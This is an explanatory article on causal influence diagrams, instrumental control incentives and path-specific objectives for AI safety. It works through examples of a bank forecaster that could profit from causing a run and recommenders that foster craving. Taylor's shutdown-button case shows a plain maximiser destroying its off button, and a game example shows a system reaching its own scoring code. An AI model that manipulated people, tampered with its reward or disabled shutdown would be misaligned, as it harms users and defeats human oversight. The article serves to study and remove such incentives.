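# Causal influence diagrams and path-specific objectives for AI answers that must not steer the world

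## The problem, and the causal diagrams used to state it

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision. It contains the choice, the parts of the world that the choice can affect, and the quantity that scores the result. Decision analysts invented the predecessors of these diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have used CIDs to work out what a machine would gain, under the objective its designers wrote, by influencing particular parts of the world.

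An AI system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Their actions can determine whether an answer turns out to be correct, so a training objective that rewards correct answers may reward an answer for leading people to make it true. Causal influence diagrams give a precise way to state when an objective has this property. One proposed fix is to use path-specific objectives, which credit an answer only for effects that occur through permitted causal paths.

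### A forecast that depositors read

Suppose a system issues one forecast about a bank for the coming week. It can output "run", meaning that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, or "calm", or it can stay silent. A forecast that comes true scores 1, while a failed forecast or silence scores 0. Depositors read the forecast. A run follows with probability 0.9 after "run", 0.3 after "calm", and 0.4 after silence. The numbers are invented, and their exact values don't matter.

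| Output | Chance of a run | Chance of no run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "calm" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| silence | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

A system that maximises its expected score outputs "run", which scores 0.9 against 0.7 for the alternative. The designers wanted accurate forecasts, not a run, but "run" is the most accurate forecast available, partly because issuing it raises the chance of a run from 0.4 to 0.9. An auditor who compared the forecasts with later events would find the system right nine times in ten and might well approve of it.

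*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week, which scares off the investors who were keeping the company alive. It also gives the opposite example of a published stock-price forecast that would have been right if traders had not heard it. A system rewarded for being right has an incentive to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts and avoid self-defeating ones.

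Here, "influence" can mean that the output affects the world, that the objective depends on that effect, or that the system aims at it. These are not always true together. If the designers scored the forecast only on its spelling, "run" would still frighten depositors, but the score would be the same whatever the depositors did. If the system forecast rainfall instead, its score would depend on the weather, but the forecast would not change the weather. The bank forecast is a problem because the output affects the outcome and the score depends on the outcome.

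Aiming is harder to define. Suppose two systems both output "run", so their forecasts alone don't distinguish them. One learned from an archive of bank failures and outputs "run" about every bank. The other works out which forecast will score best. If depositors stop reading forecasts, and a run has probability 0.4 whatever the system outputs, then "run" has an expected score of 0.4 and "calm" has 0.6. The score-maximiser switches to "calm", while the other system still outputs "run". *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) bases its account of agency on this kind of difference. Drawing on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, it says that an adaptive agent would act differently if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

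A diagram can settle the questions about the world and the objective. It settles the question about aiming only if one assumes that the system does whatever maximises its score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call this assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. The question about aiming needs separate evidence for a learned system, meaning a trained neural network rather than an agent assumed to maximise a stated objective. Trial and error may have taught a network that "run" scores well without giving it any model of depositors.

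### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. The arrows never form a loop. Carey and colleagues give the working sense of "cause": A causes B if an intervention from outside that changes A would also bring about a change in B, and A causes B *directly* if this holds even when every other variable in the model stays fixed. The bank graph has four nodes, the forecast D, the depositors' behaviour B, the outcome O and the score U, and two routes from the forecast to the score:

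- D → U
- D → B → O → U

The short route exists because the scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome, so the score depends directly on the forecast. The long route runs through the depositors. A *downstream variable* is anything the forecast can causally affect, here the depositors, the outcome and the score. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, so the parents of U are D and O.

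Observing a variable is different from changing it. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies most of this formalism. Whether a garden sprinkler is on depends on the season, so someone who sees it running learns something about the season and therefore about the chance of rain, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. Similarly, suppose a veteran bank analyst warns of a run only after seeing bad accounts. Runs would often follow her warnings even if no depositor heard them, because the bad accounts cause both. The probabilities in the table instead describe what happens when someone sets the forecast, whatever the state of the bank.

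Pearl writes do(X=x) for setting a variable X to the value x. Its exact definition requires a *structural causal model*, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out in Pearl's form. In this model, a deterministic function computes each variable's value from its parents in the graph and its own *exogenous* variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

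In the bank example, the depositors' private chance variable is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. It represents their nerve that week, with low numbers meaning they are jumpy. They withdraw en masse if the number is at most 4 after silence, at most 3 after a forecast of "calm", or at most 9 after a forecast of "run". The outcome is a run exactly when they withdraw en masse, and the score is 1 exactly when the forecast matches the outcome. These functions reproduce the probabilities in the table.

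The *potential response* of a variable is the value it would take if an intervention set some other variable. In symbols, $O_{\text{silence}}$ is the outcome under do(D=silence), and $O_{\text{run}}$ is the outcome under do(D=run). Once the draw is known, every potential response is known too:

| Draw | $O_{\text{run}}$ | $O_{\text{calm}}$ | $O_{\text{silence}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | run | run | run |
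| 4 | run | no run | run |
| 5 to 9 | run | no run | no run |
| 10 | no run | no run | no run |

In four draws out of ten, the bank would have had a run even if the system had made no forecast. In five draws, the "run" forecast causes a run that would not otherwise have happened.

### Nested potential responses

The goal is to measure how well the forecast "run" would have scored without the panic that the forecast itself caused. No single intervention on the graph does this. Setting do(D=run) includes the effect of the panic. Setting do(O=no run) excludes runs caused by the panic, but it also excludes runs that would have happened anyway, so "run" scores 0 by construction.

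The answer needs one potential response inside another. The long route must carry the outcome as it would have been under silence, while the scoring rule still receives the forecast "run". The expression is $U_{\text{run},\,O_{\text{silence}}}$, and one reads it from the inside out: find the outcome under silence, then score "run" against it. For draws 1 to 4 the outcome under silence is a run, so the score is 1. For draws 5 to 10 it is no run, so the score is 0. Hence

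$$E[U_{\text{run},\,O_{\text{silence}}}] = P(O_{\text{silence}} = \text{run}) = 0.4.$$

The forecast's ordinary expected score was 0.9. The 0.5 difference comes from draws 5 to 9, where "run" is right only because the system gave that answer.

This device comes from Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 paper whose online copy carries the later date. In his main example, a drug gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease or change the drug's effect. Pearl defines two ways to isolate the drug's direct effect. The *controlled* direct effect is the drug's effect when everyone's aspirin is fixed at some chosen dose. The *natural* direct effect is its effect when each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken untreated. The two can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works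 only together with aspirin, her natural direct effect is zero because she would take no aspirin untreated, but her controlled direct effect at a non-zero dose is positive.

Pearl's reason for wanting the natural version applies almost unchanged to the bank. A manufacturer considering reformulating the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs to know how patients would fare if only that causal route were removed. Setting "headache" to zero for everybody would not answer this, because people also get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, removing the panic is different from assuming that no bank ever fails. Pearl also describes a firm that is considering hiding a decision from a competitor and needs to know what the decision would be worth without the competitor's reaction. The question about the forecast is the same, with depositors in place of the competitor.

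Such quantities are hard to estimate because they compare what happens under one action with what would have happened to the same unit under another, and a bank gets only one forecast in a given week. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that ordinary experiments on two separate groups cannot in general estimate them without further assumptions. The bank example avoids this difficulty because its score is a fixed function of forecast and outcome. Calculating the average of 0.4 requires only the frequency of runs after silence, which a forecaster could learn by staying silent about many similar banks.

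Everitt, Ortega and colleagues report a related complaint from the statistician Philip Dawid, that deterministic functions force the modeller to specify relationships he may know nothing about, and that those arbitrary choices can change the answer to a counterfactual question. In the bank example, suppose that silence leads to a run on draws 7 to 10 instead of draws 1 to 4, with everything else as before. Every probability in the first table stays the same. But among the 9 draws where a bank has a run after the forecast "run", the number where it would also have had one after silence falls from 4 to 3. So a claim about who is to blame for one particular run rests on functions that no experiment of this kind could check. The expected nested score does not change, because silence still produces a run on four draws out of ten. This second result matters more here, because a training objective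 works with expected scores.

### Decisions, scores and policies

Unlike the graphs so far, a CID shows that someone chooses the forecast and that the result is scored. Everitt and colleagues (2021) define a CID as a causal graph with three classes of node: *decision* nodes, *utility* nodes, which hold the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximise, and *structure* nodes for the rest of the world. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. In the bank graph, D is the decision, U is the utility, and B and O are structure nodes.

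Arrows into a decision are called *information links* and show what the decision-maker can see when choosing. The bank forecast example has none because its system observes nothing. If the system could read the bank's accounts, the graph would gain a node for the accounts, an information link from that node to D, and probably an arrow from it to the depositors.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomized, for making a decision based on what the information links supply. The bank system observes nothing, so its policy is just a probability for each output. If it outputs "run" with probability p and "calm" with probability q, its expected score is 0.9p + 0.7q. This is highest when p = 1, so the only *optimal policy* is to forecast a run every time.

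The graph contains no numbers, so computing anything requires a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). A SCIM consists of a CID, an exogenous variable for every node, a probability distribution under which the exogenous variables are independent, and a function for every node except the decisions. All variables take finitely many values, and utilities are real numbers. Decisions have no function because the decision-maker chooses it. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses have the meanings given above. The bank forecast with its ten draws is a SCIM, and the always-"run" policy turns it into a model in which a run has probability 0.9.

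Nested responses work the same way in larger systems. The running example of the 2021 paper is a recommender that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since some are more interesting than others, and also by shifting the user's opinions. The nested response $U_{O_d}$ stands for the clicks that the usual post would receive if some other post d had already shifted the user's opinion. The bank example has the same structure, with forecasts in place of posts and the state of the bank in place of opinions. A forecast affects the score both directly and through its influence on people.

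Separating the graph from the numbers is useful because a designer can often say whether depositors read forecasts, but can seldom say how strongly they react to them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that many causal relationships follow directly from design choices. In the bank graph, both arrows into the score do, since the designers wrote the scoring rule. Only the arrows through the depositors and on to the outcome require knowledge of the world. Once drawn, the graph alone is enough to test for an *instrumental control incentive*, which is an incentive to influence a variable because the influence changes the score. The test is whether the graph has a path from the decision through that variable to the utility.

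The graph doesn't show how large an effect is. If the probability of a run after "run" were 0.45 instead of 0.9, every arrow would stay in place, but "calm" would beat "run" by 0.7 to 0.45 and the optimal policy would never cause a panic. According to the 2021 paper, its graphical results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. According to its 2019 predecessor, a graph can overestimate incentives, since an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to cases where one event changes which arrows exist afterwards, as when a regulator reads the first alarming forecast and bans all the rest. A decision tree handles such cases better because it branches on each event, but it takes up far more room.

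### Where the diagrams came from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented the influence diagram, the predecessor of the causal influence diagram. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s, while Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates it to the late 1970s. Until then, decision analysts had drawn trees, which soon become too large for a page because they branch at every choice and every chance event. The original manuscript circulated as a technical report from 1981 and was published in a journal only in 2005, as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. Howard and Matheson begin it by complaining that mathematical tools communicate poorly with the many people who have no training in them. They intended the diagrams to be legible to a client and usable by a computer.

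Influence diagrams were slower to catch on in automated reasoning. The retrospective note *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* attributes this to the original version's lack of formal underpinning. It also explains how research came to focus instead on Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence with no decisions in them.

The arrows in an influence diagram did not have to mean causation. Heckerman and Shachter show this in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994, online copy 2013) with a bet on a fair coin. You choose heads or tails, and you win if you guess right. If the diagram leaves out the coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side you pick. An ordinary influence diagram therefore needs no arrow from the bet to winning, although the bet decides whether you win on any given toss. Heckerman and Shachter added the requirement that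 once the parents of a variable are settled, no decision can change that variable any further. They called a diagram that meets this requirement a "causal influence diagram", so the term is a quarter of a century older than its use in AI safety.

Their requirement is weaker than the modern one because it constrains only what lies downstream of a decision. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues required every arrow in the graph to be causal in Pearl's sense. The 2021 paper added the structural functions that nested responses require, and credited the idea of such a model to an informal version Dawid published in 2002. Jern and Kemp in 2011, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, had already used influence diagrams with causal arrows to model how people make decisions. The merger of 2019 to 2021 therefore largely tightened existing definitions, but its purpose was newer. Earlier work on which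 observations matter to a decision had mostly tried to speed up the search for a good policy. This work took the optimal policy as a prediction of what a trained system would do, and used it to study what that system would try to influence.

Hammond and colleagues have since extended the formalism to games with several agents, and an open-source Python package, PyCID, implements the basic definitions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), intended for economic modelling, adds explicit constraints on what an agent may choose, inputs with no probability distribution, and decisions that recur over time. The bank forecast doesn't require these extensions because it involves one system making one choice among three outputs.

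## Instrumental control incentives: when an objective rewards influence over a variable

A table of expected scores was enough to show that the bank system gains by frightening depositors. With more variables, a designer needs a definition that can be applied to each one to tell whether influence over it changes the score. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford reached the current definition in three steps between 2019 and 2021, and faults in the first version explain its form.

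### Control that the system does not have

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an *intervention incentive*. Suppose the decision-maker could not only choose its decision but also rewrite the rule that determines some other variable X. If this extra power would raise the best expected score, there is an intervention incentive on X. With π for the policy and g for the new rule, the condition is

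$$\max_{\pi,\,g} E_\pi[U_g] > \max_\pi E_\pi[U].$$

Decision analysts already called this gain the *value of control*. In the bank example, a system that could also dictate the depositors' behaviour would make them run every week, forecast "run", and score 1 instead of 0.9. So there is an intervention incentive on the depositors.

An intervention incentive can also exist on a variable the system cannot influence, such as the weather. A system that forecasts tomorrow's rain in a town where it rains on seven days out of ten does best by always forecasting rain, which scores 0.7. It would score 1 if it could control the weather, so there is an intervention incentive on the weather, although no forecast can make it rain. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's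 immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring the resignation about. They conclude that the incentives defined in 2019 overstate what shapes a policy.

The 2019 definition also includes variables that influence the decision. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories to eat, using step counts from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would make the step counts more accurate and the recommendations more useful, so there is an intervention incentive on the firmware. But the diagram has no path from the recommendation to the firmware, so the recommendation cannot affect it.

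The intervention incentive can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the forecast "run" caused a run on all ten draws instead of nine. It would then score 1, and additional control of the depositors would add nothing. The intervention incentive on the depositors would vanish just when the system's control over them became complete. This happens because the value of control measures what additional control would be worth, while the worry here is about the control the system already has.

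### The definition, applied to the bank

Carey and colleagues replaced the intervention incentive with a *control incentive*, which Everitt and colleagues renamed the *instrumental control incentive* (ICI) in 2021. The new definition counts only influence that the decision actually has. Under an optimal policy, there is an ICI on X if the expected score would change if X responded as though the decision had been some alternative d, while the original decision still applied everywhere else.

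Formally, there is an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some decision d gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

Here U is the sum of all the utility nodes, and $pa_D$ is what the decision-maker observes before choosing. The bank system observes nothing. The 2021 wording does not specify whether the inequality must hold for one d or for every d. One must be enough, because d could be the optimal decision itself, and then the two sides would be equal. Carey and colleagues wrote "there exists" in 2020, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition the same way.

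One table holds all the numbers needed to apply the definition to the bank. Each row fixes the forecast that the scoring rule receives, and each column fixes the forecast that the depositors respond to.

| Forecast scored | Depositors respond to "run" | Depositors respond to "calm" | Depositors respond to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "calm" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

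The entries where the two forecasts agree are the ordinary expected scores. The optimal forecast is "run", so checking for an ICI means comparing entries along the top row. If the depositors respond as they would have to "calm", the forecast "run" is right only on draws 1 to 3, and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. There is therefore an ICI on the depositors. The same drop in score shows an ICI on the outcome, and there is trivially one on the score itself. There is none on the weather in the rain example, because the forecast doesn't affect which days it rains.

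Pearl calls this difference a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable. Its counterpart is the natural direct effect, which he used for the drug and the aspirin.

The definition uses "≠" rather than ">", so "incentive" is broader here than in ordinary speech. If a "run" forecast always brings complaints, and each week with complaints lowers the system's score by 0.1, "run" scores 0.8 and still beats "calm", which scores 0.7. If the forecast stayed "run" but the complaints responded as they would to "calm", the score would be 0.9, so there is an ICI on complaints even though the system would do better without them. Nor does an ICI on the depositors always mean an incentive to frighten them. In the variant where "run" causes a run with probability only 0.45, and "calm" is optimal, letting the depositors respond as they would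 to "run" lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.55. There is still an ICI on the depositors, but here the objective rewards reassuring them.

### The path test and its proof

Nobody has to compute a table to find out where an ICI is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision *admits* an ICI on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

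decision → … → X → … → utility.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM with that diagram, meaning at least one choice of functions and probabilities, has the incentive. The corresponding test for intervention incentives required only a path from X to a utility node, but one first had to delete every information link that an optimal policy could ignore. The ICI test can skip that step because information links all lead into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it without forming a loop.

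For the first half of the proof, suppose the diagram has no such path. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, X takes the same value under every decision, so making it respond to d instead changes nothing. In the second, X may change but the score does not. Either way the two expected scores are equal, so there is no ICI.

This half of the proof doesn't assume that the policy is optimal. Without the path, no policy gains or loses anything through X. Ruling out an incentive therefore doesn't require assuming perfect rationality, though the diagram must be correct.

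For the other half, suppose the diagram does have the path. We then need one SCIM in which the incentive exists. Let every variable be 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0, so X and the score both equal the decision. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which scores 1. If X responded as if the decision had been 0, the score would be 0, so there is an ICI on X.

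The example is artificial, but it shows that no one can improve the test using the diagram alone, because any rule that cleared more variables would wrongly clear X in this copying model. (The value of control over X is zero in this model, since the system already gets the maximum score.) For a real system, a missing path rules out an incentive, while a path shows only that one is possible.

A designer can remove an unwanted path by breaking it before or after X. For the recommender scored on clicks, posts will influence the user's opinions whatever the designer does, so Carey and colleagues break the path after the opinions. They would reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. This removes the ICI on opinions but keeps the one on predicted clicks, which is desirable because it leads the system to choose posts the user would like.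 The predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, so Carey and colleagues suggest training the model by showing each user only one post.

They caution that an incentive to influence a proxy can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to influence the variable itself. Suppose the bank system's score depended on the bank's share price, and the depositors' behaviour had no effect on the price that week. The diagram would have no path to the score through the depositors, and so no ICI on them. But if every forecast that lowers the share price also frightens depositors, an incentive to lower the price would lead to the same forecasts as an incentive to frighten depositors. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, which also covers side effects like this that do not improve the score.

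### Paths that carry no incentive

In the simplest case, a path carries no incentive because one of its arrows has no effect, as when depositors stop reading forecasts. But the incentive can be zero even if every arrow on the path has an effect.

Suppose a bank run happens only when withdrawals exceed 20% of deposits. In an ordinary week depositors withdraw 5%, and a "run" forecast raises this to 8%. In four weeks out of ten, bad news from elsewhere adds another 30% of deposits. The forecast affects withdrawals, and withdrawals cause runs, but neither forecast can move withdrawals across the 20% threshold. Runs therefore happen in four weeks out of ten whatever the system forecasts, so the best forecast is "calm", which scores 0.6. It would still score 0.6 if withdrawals responded as they would to a "run" forecast, so there is no instrumental control incentive on withdrawals. There is an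 intervention incentive, because a system that fully controlled withdrawals could score 1.

Effects can also cancel out on average. Suppose a run follows "run" or silence on draws 1 to 4, and follows "calm" on draws 7 to 10. The choice between "run" and "calm" now determines whether a run happens on eight draws out of ten. But runs occur with frequency 0.4 whichever forecast is given, so "calm" is optimal with a score of 0.6, and its score stays at 0.6 if the depositors respond as they would to "run" or silence. The ICI on the depositors is zero because the definition compares averages. This is the right comparison for a system that maximises an average, but "calm" still causes the runs on draws 7 to 10.

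Checking whether an incentive that the diagram allows is actually present therefore requires some knowledge of how people respond. An auditor who knew how often a run follows each possible forecast could fill in the whole table for the bank without knowing anything about how the system works.

### Incentives and intentions

An ICI is a property of an objective and an environment. There are also formal definitions, for the same diagrams, of what an agent *intends*. Ward and colleagues base theirs on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action were the outcome guaranteed under another action too. In their example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would not water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

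For a single variable X, an agent following policy π intends to influence X, compared with an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$, if

$$E_\pi[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{X_\pi}].$$

The right-hand side is the alternative's expected score when X is guaranteed to behave as it does under π. The full definition also allows several variables to be joint reasons for an action, as when Alice gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction. It excludes side effects by requiring that the set of variables be no larger than necessary. It also allows the guarantee to apply only in some circumstances, so an agent can intend an outcome in the weeks when the outcome depends on its action, but not in weeks when it would have happened anyway.

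Ward and colleagues made some of these changes to fix a fault like the one in the 2019 intervention incentive. For example, a recommender might score highest when its user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends to bring about this outcome, even though its recommendations don't put anyone to sleep. Under the revised definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes its decision can affect.

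The graphical test for intention is the same as for an ICI, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Ward and colleagues prove that the test is sound and complete for intention too. This means only that the same diagrams allow both intention and an ICI. For particular numbers, a variable can meet one definition but not the other, as in the bank example.

By this definition, the bank system intends to get a good score but does not intend to influence the depositors, although there is an ICI on them. The first column of the table shows the scores when the depositors are guaranteed to respond as they do to "run". The forecast "calm" then scores 0.1 and silence scores 0, so neither is as good as "run", which scores 0.9. Guaranteeing the panic on only some draws does not help, because a panic can only turn a correct "calm" into a wrong one.

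The result is odd, but it follows from the forecast's two roles: it causes the run and also has to match it. If a run were certain, the system would therefore still forecast "run", and with more reason than before, whereas Alice's watering only has to cause its effect. The ICI test keeps the chosen action and removes its influence on X, while the intention test keeps the influence and changes the action. The gain from a self-fulfilling forecast comes from the forecast and the panic together, and only the ICI test detects it. The ICI is therefore the better test for catching such forecasts, and a finding that the system never intended the run does not rule them out.

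The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The recommender knows which, and scores 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything that matches the preference, and also anything addictive. Matching the preference and always showing addictive content are therefore both optimal policies, each with a score of 1. We can add a variable for the craving that addictive content produces. If the recommender matches the preference, craving makes no difference to the score, because the user watches anyway. An ICI on craving would require influence on craving to change the score under every optimal policy, so there is none.

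But suppose the recommender always shows addictive content. Always showing comedy scores 0.5 but would score 1 if craving were guaranteed, so compared with that policy, the recommender intends to cause craving. Compared with the policy of matching the preference, which already scores 1 with nothing guaranteed, it has no intention regarding craving. The definition therefore includes a reference set of alternative policies, which whoever applies the definition has to choose.

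Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Judging intention therefore requires a diagram of the world as the agent understands it, whereas a designer can check an objective for ICIs using a diagram of the world as it is.

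### One decision, an optimal policy, a known graph

The definition and its test cover diagrams with a single decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, this is enough for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and for problems where each choice is rewarded immediately. It is also enough for longer sequences of actions if one treats the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which action influences the variable.

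Alternatively, one can fix the policy for every later decision, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to the decision analyst Ross Shachter. Each later decision then becomes an ordinary structure node, leaving only the earliest decision to analyse.

Suppose the bank system speaks in two successive weeks and earns its score only in the second. In the first week it can be measured, which earns the depositors' trust, or reckless, which loses it. Depositors who trust the system respond to its second forecast as in the original example. Those who don't ignore it, and run with probability 0.4. To find out whether there is an ICI on trust, one must say what the system will do in the second week:

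| Policy in the second week | Score if trusted | Score if not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| always "run" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| always "calm" | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "run" if trusted, otherwise "calm" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| always silent | 0 | 0 |

The first three policies give an ICI on trust, though the value of trust ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 between them. If the system will be silent, there is no ICI. The diagram does not specify the system's later behaviour. The natural choice is to assume the best later policy, which adapts to trust, but a system that will not follow that policy has different incentives now.

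The ICI is sensitive to ties because it requires influence to matter under *every* optimal policy. In the recommender example, there was no ICI on craving because matching the user's preference scored exactly as well as showing addictive content. If the recommender misreads the preference once in a hundred times, matching it scores 0.99 while addictive content still scores 1, so always showing addictive content becomes the only optimal policy. Without the craving, the user would stop watching and the score would drop to 0, so there is now an ICI on craving. The absence of an ICI is therefore weak reassurance when it depends on a tie. The missing-path result holds for every policy, so it avoids this problem and carries over most easily to a trained network, which may not be optimal.

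Identifying an ICI requires the right causal graph, and records of past behaviour may not be enough to find it. Suppose depositors always run after the forecast "run" and never after "calm", and the bank fails exactly when they run. The withdrawals may cause the failure, or lenders may read the same forecast and cut off the bank's credit, in which case the withdrawals alone would have done no harm. Records of forecasts, withdrawals and failures would look the same in both cases, but the graph has a path through the depositors, and an ICI on them, only in the first. Everitt and colleagues make this point with a pair of abstract diagrams. Telling the two cases apart would require intervening on the withdrawals or knowing how the bank works.

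A designer can also leave out an arrow because nobody thought the influence was possible. The 2019 paper gives an example from the video game *Super Mario*, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A reasonable diagram of the game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that computes the score, so the ICI test would not flag that program. The older intervention incentive test would still flag it, because a player who could rewrite the program would score higher. Although the older test is too broad for predicting behaviour, it is still useful for listing the variables that would be worth influencing if the system found a way to reach them. A mistake in the diagram would matter most at those variables.

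## Path-specific objectives: crediting an action only through permitted causal paths

A designer who finds an unwanted control incentive could keep the forecasts from depositors, but then the forecasts would be of little use. A *path-specific objective* (PSO) instead changes only what earns credit. Depositors still read the forecast "run" and may still panic, but the forecaster earns no credit for a run that its forecast caused.

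### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. One of the motivating cases is a system whose reward comes out of a computer program that the system could rewrite. Let A be the system's action, B the thing whose influence should not count (the program's source code), and C whatever the utility U depends on (the reward signal). Taylor's rule uses two actions at once. One comes from a distribution d and determines B, while the other comes from a distribution d′ and determines everything else:

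$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

A distribution d is optimal if no other distribution d′ scores higher than d when d determines B for both. So the system treats the channel B as fixed by its own usual behaviour and does the best it can given that. The definition is circular, because the system is also choosing its usual behaviour. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a solution always exists.

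Taylor illustrates the rule with a system that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The variable B is whether the button is pressed. The designers want the system to make paperclips if it isn't pressed and to shut down if it is.

| Action | Button ends up | Actual score | Score if B is "unpressed" | Score if B is "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
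| press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| make 10 paperclips | pressed, by a human | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. For example, if the system always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, and given a pressed button it would do better to shut down at once. The only solution is to choose at random, with equal probability, between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips. Both actions then score 5 by the rule, against 4.5 for destroying the button. This removes the incentive to destroy the button, but both remaining actions have an actual score of 0.

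The rule also works badly in the bank example. If the system always forecasts "run", depositors panic, and "run" is then the best forecast. Always forecasting "calm" is a solution for the same reason, and so is forecasting "run" one time in three. The self-fulfilling forecast survives because the rule ignores the current forecast's effect on depositors, while their behaviour still depends on what the system usually forecasts. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the post, suggests making B artificially independent of the action instead. Someone must then choose which distribution of actions B comes from, and that choice matters a great deal.

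A reader's comment under Taylor's post raises a different problem. The system sees a fair coin land before it acts, and somebody later presses the button if and only if the coin came up heads. The designers want a paperclip if the button is pressed and a staple if it isn't. The rule draws the button's state independently of the coin, so if the paperclip is worth more, the system makes paperclips however the coin landed. Another commenter thought ignoring a channel should mean exactly this. The first replied that one would also like the system to react to events correlated with the channel, without trying to influence the channel.

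### Switching off a path

Pearl's path-specific effect solves the coin problem, because it changes what a variable responds to and leaves all the chance events as they were. It needs a reference action x*, and a choice of which arrows in the graph remain active. Call the set of active arrows g. Each variable's parents then fall into two groups, those that reach it by an active arrow and those that do not. The variable responds normally to parents in the first group. It responds to the rest as though they had the values they would take under x*:

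$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u\big).$$

Here u stands for the exogenous variables and $\bar g$ for the inactive arrows. The path-specific effect of an action x is the total effect of switching from x* to x in this modified model.

In the bank example, the inactive arrow is the one from the forecast to the depositors, and the reference action is silence. In the modified model, "run" gets the nested score from earlier, 0.4. Silence scores 0, so the path-specific effect of "run" is also 0.4.

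Suppose the system could read the bank's accounts, which showed whether the week's draw was 4 or lower. Pearl's version uses the same draw on every path, so the best policy is to forecast "run" in those weeks and "calm" in the others, which scores 1. If the depositors' behaviour came from a fresh draw, they would run with probability 0.4 whatever the accounts showed. The best policy would then be to forecast "calm" every week, which would score 0.6, and the accounts would not help.

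Pearl switches off arrows because holding variables constant often can't isolate a path. To measure the effect of X on Y along X → Z → W → Y, one cannot fix Z or W, since both must change for the effect to reach Y. His everyday example is a law that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender. The law switches off the direct path from gender to hiring without changing anyone's gender or qualifications, and gender can still affect hiring through qualifications.

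### Delicate state

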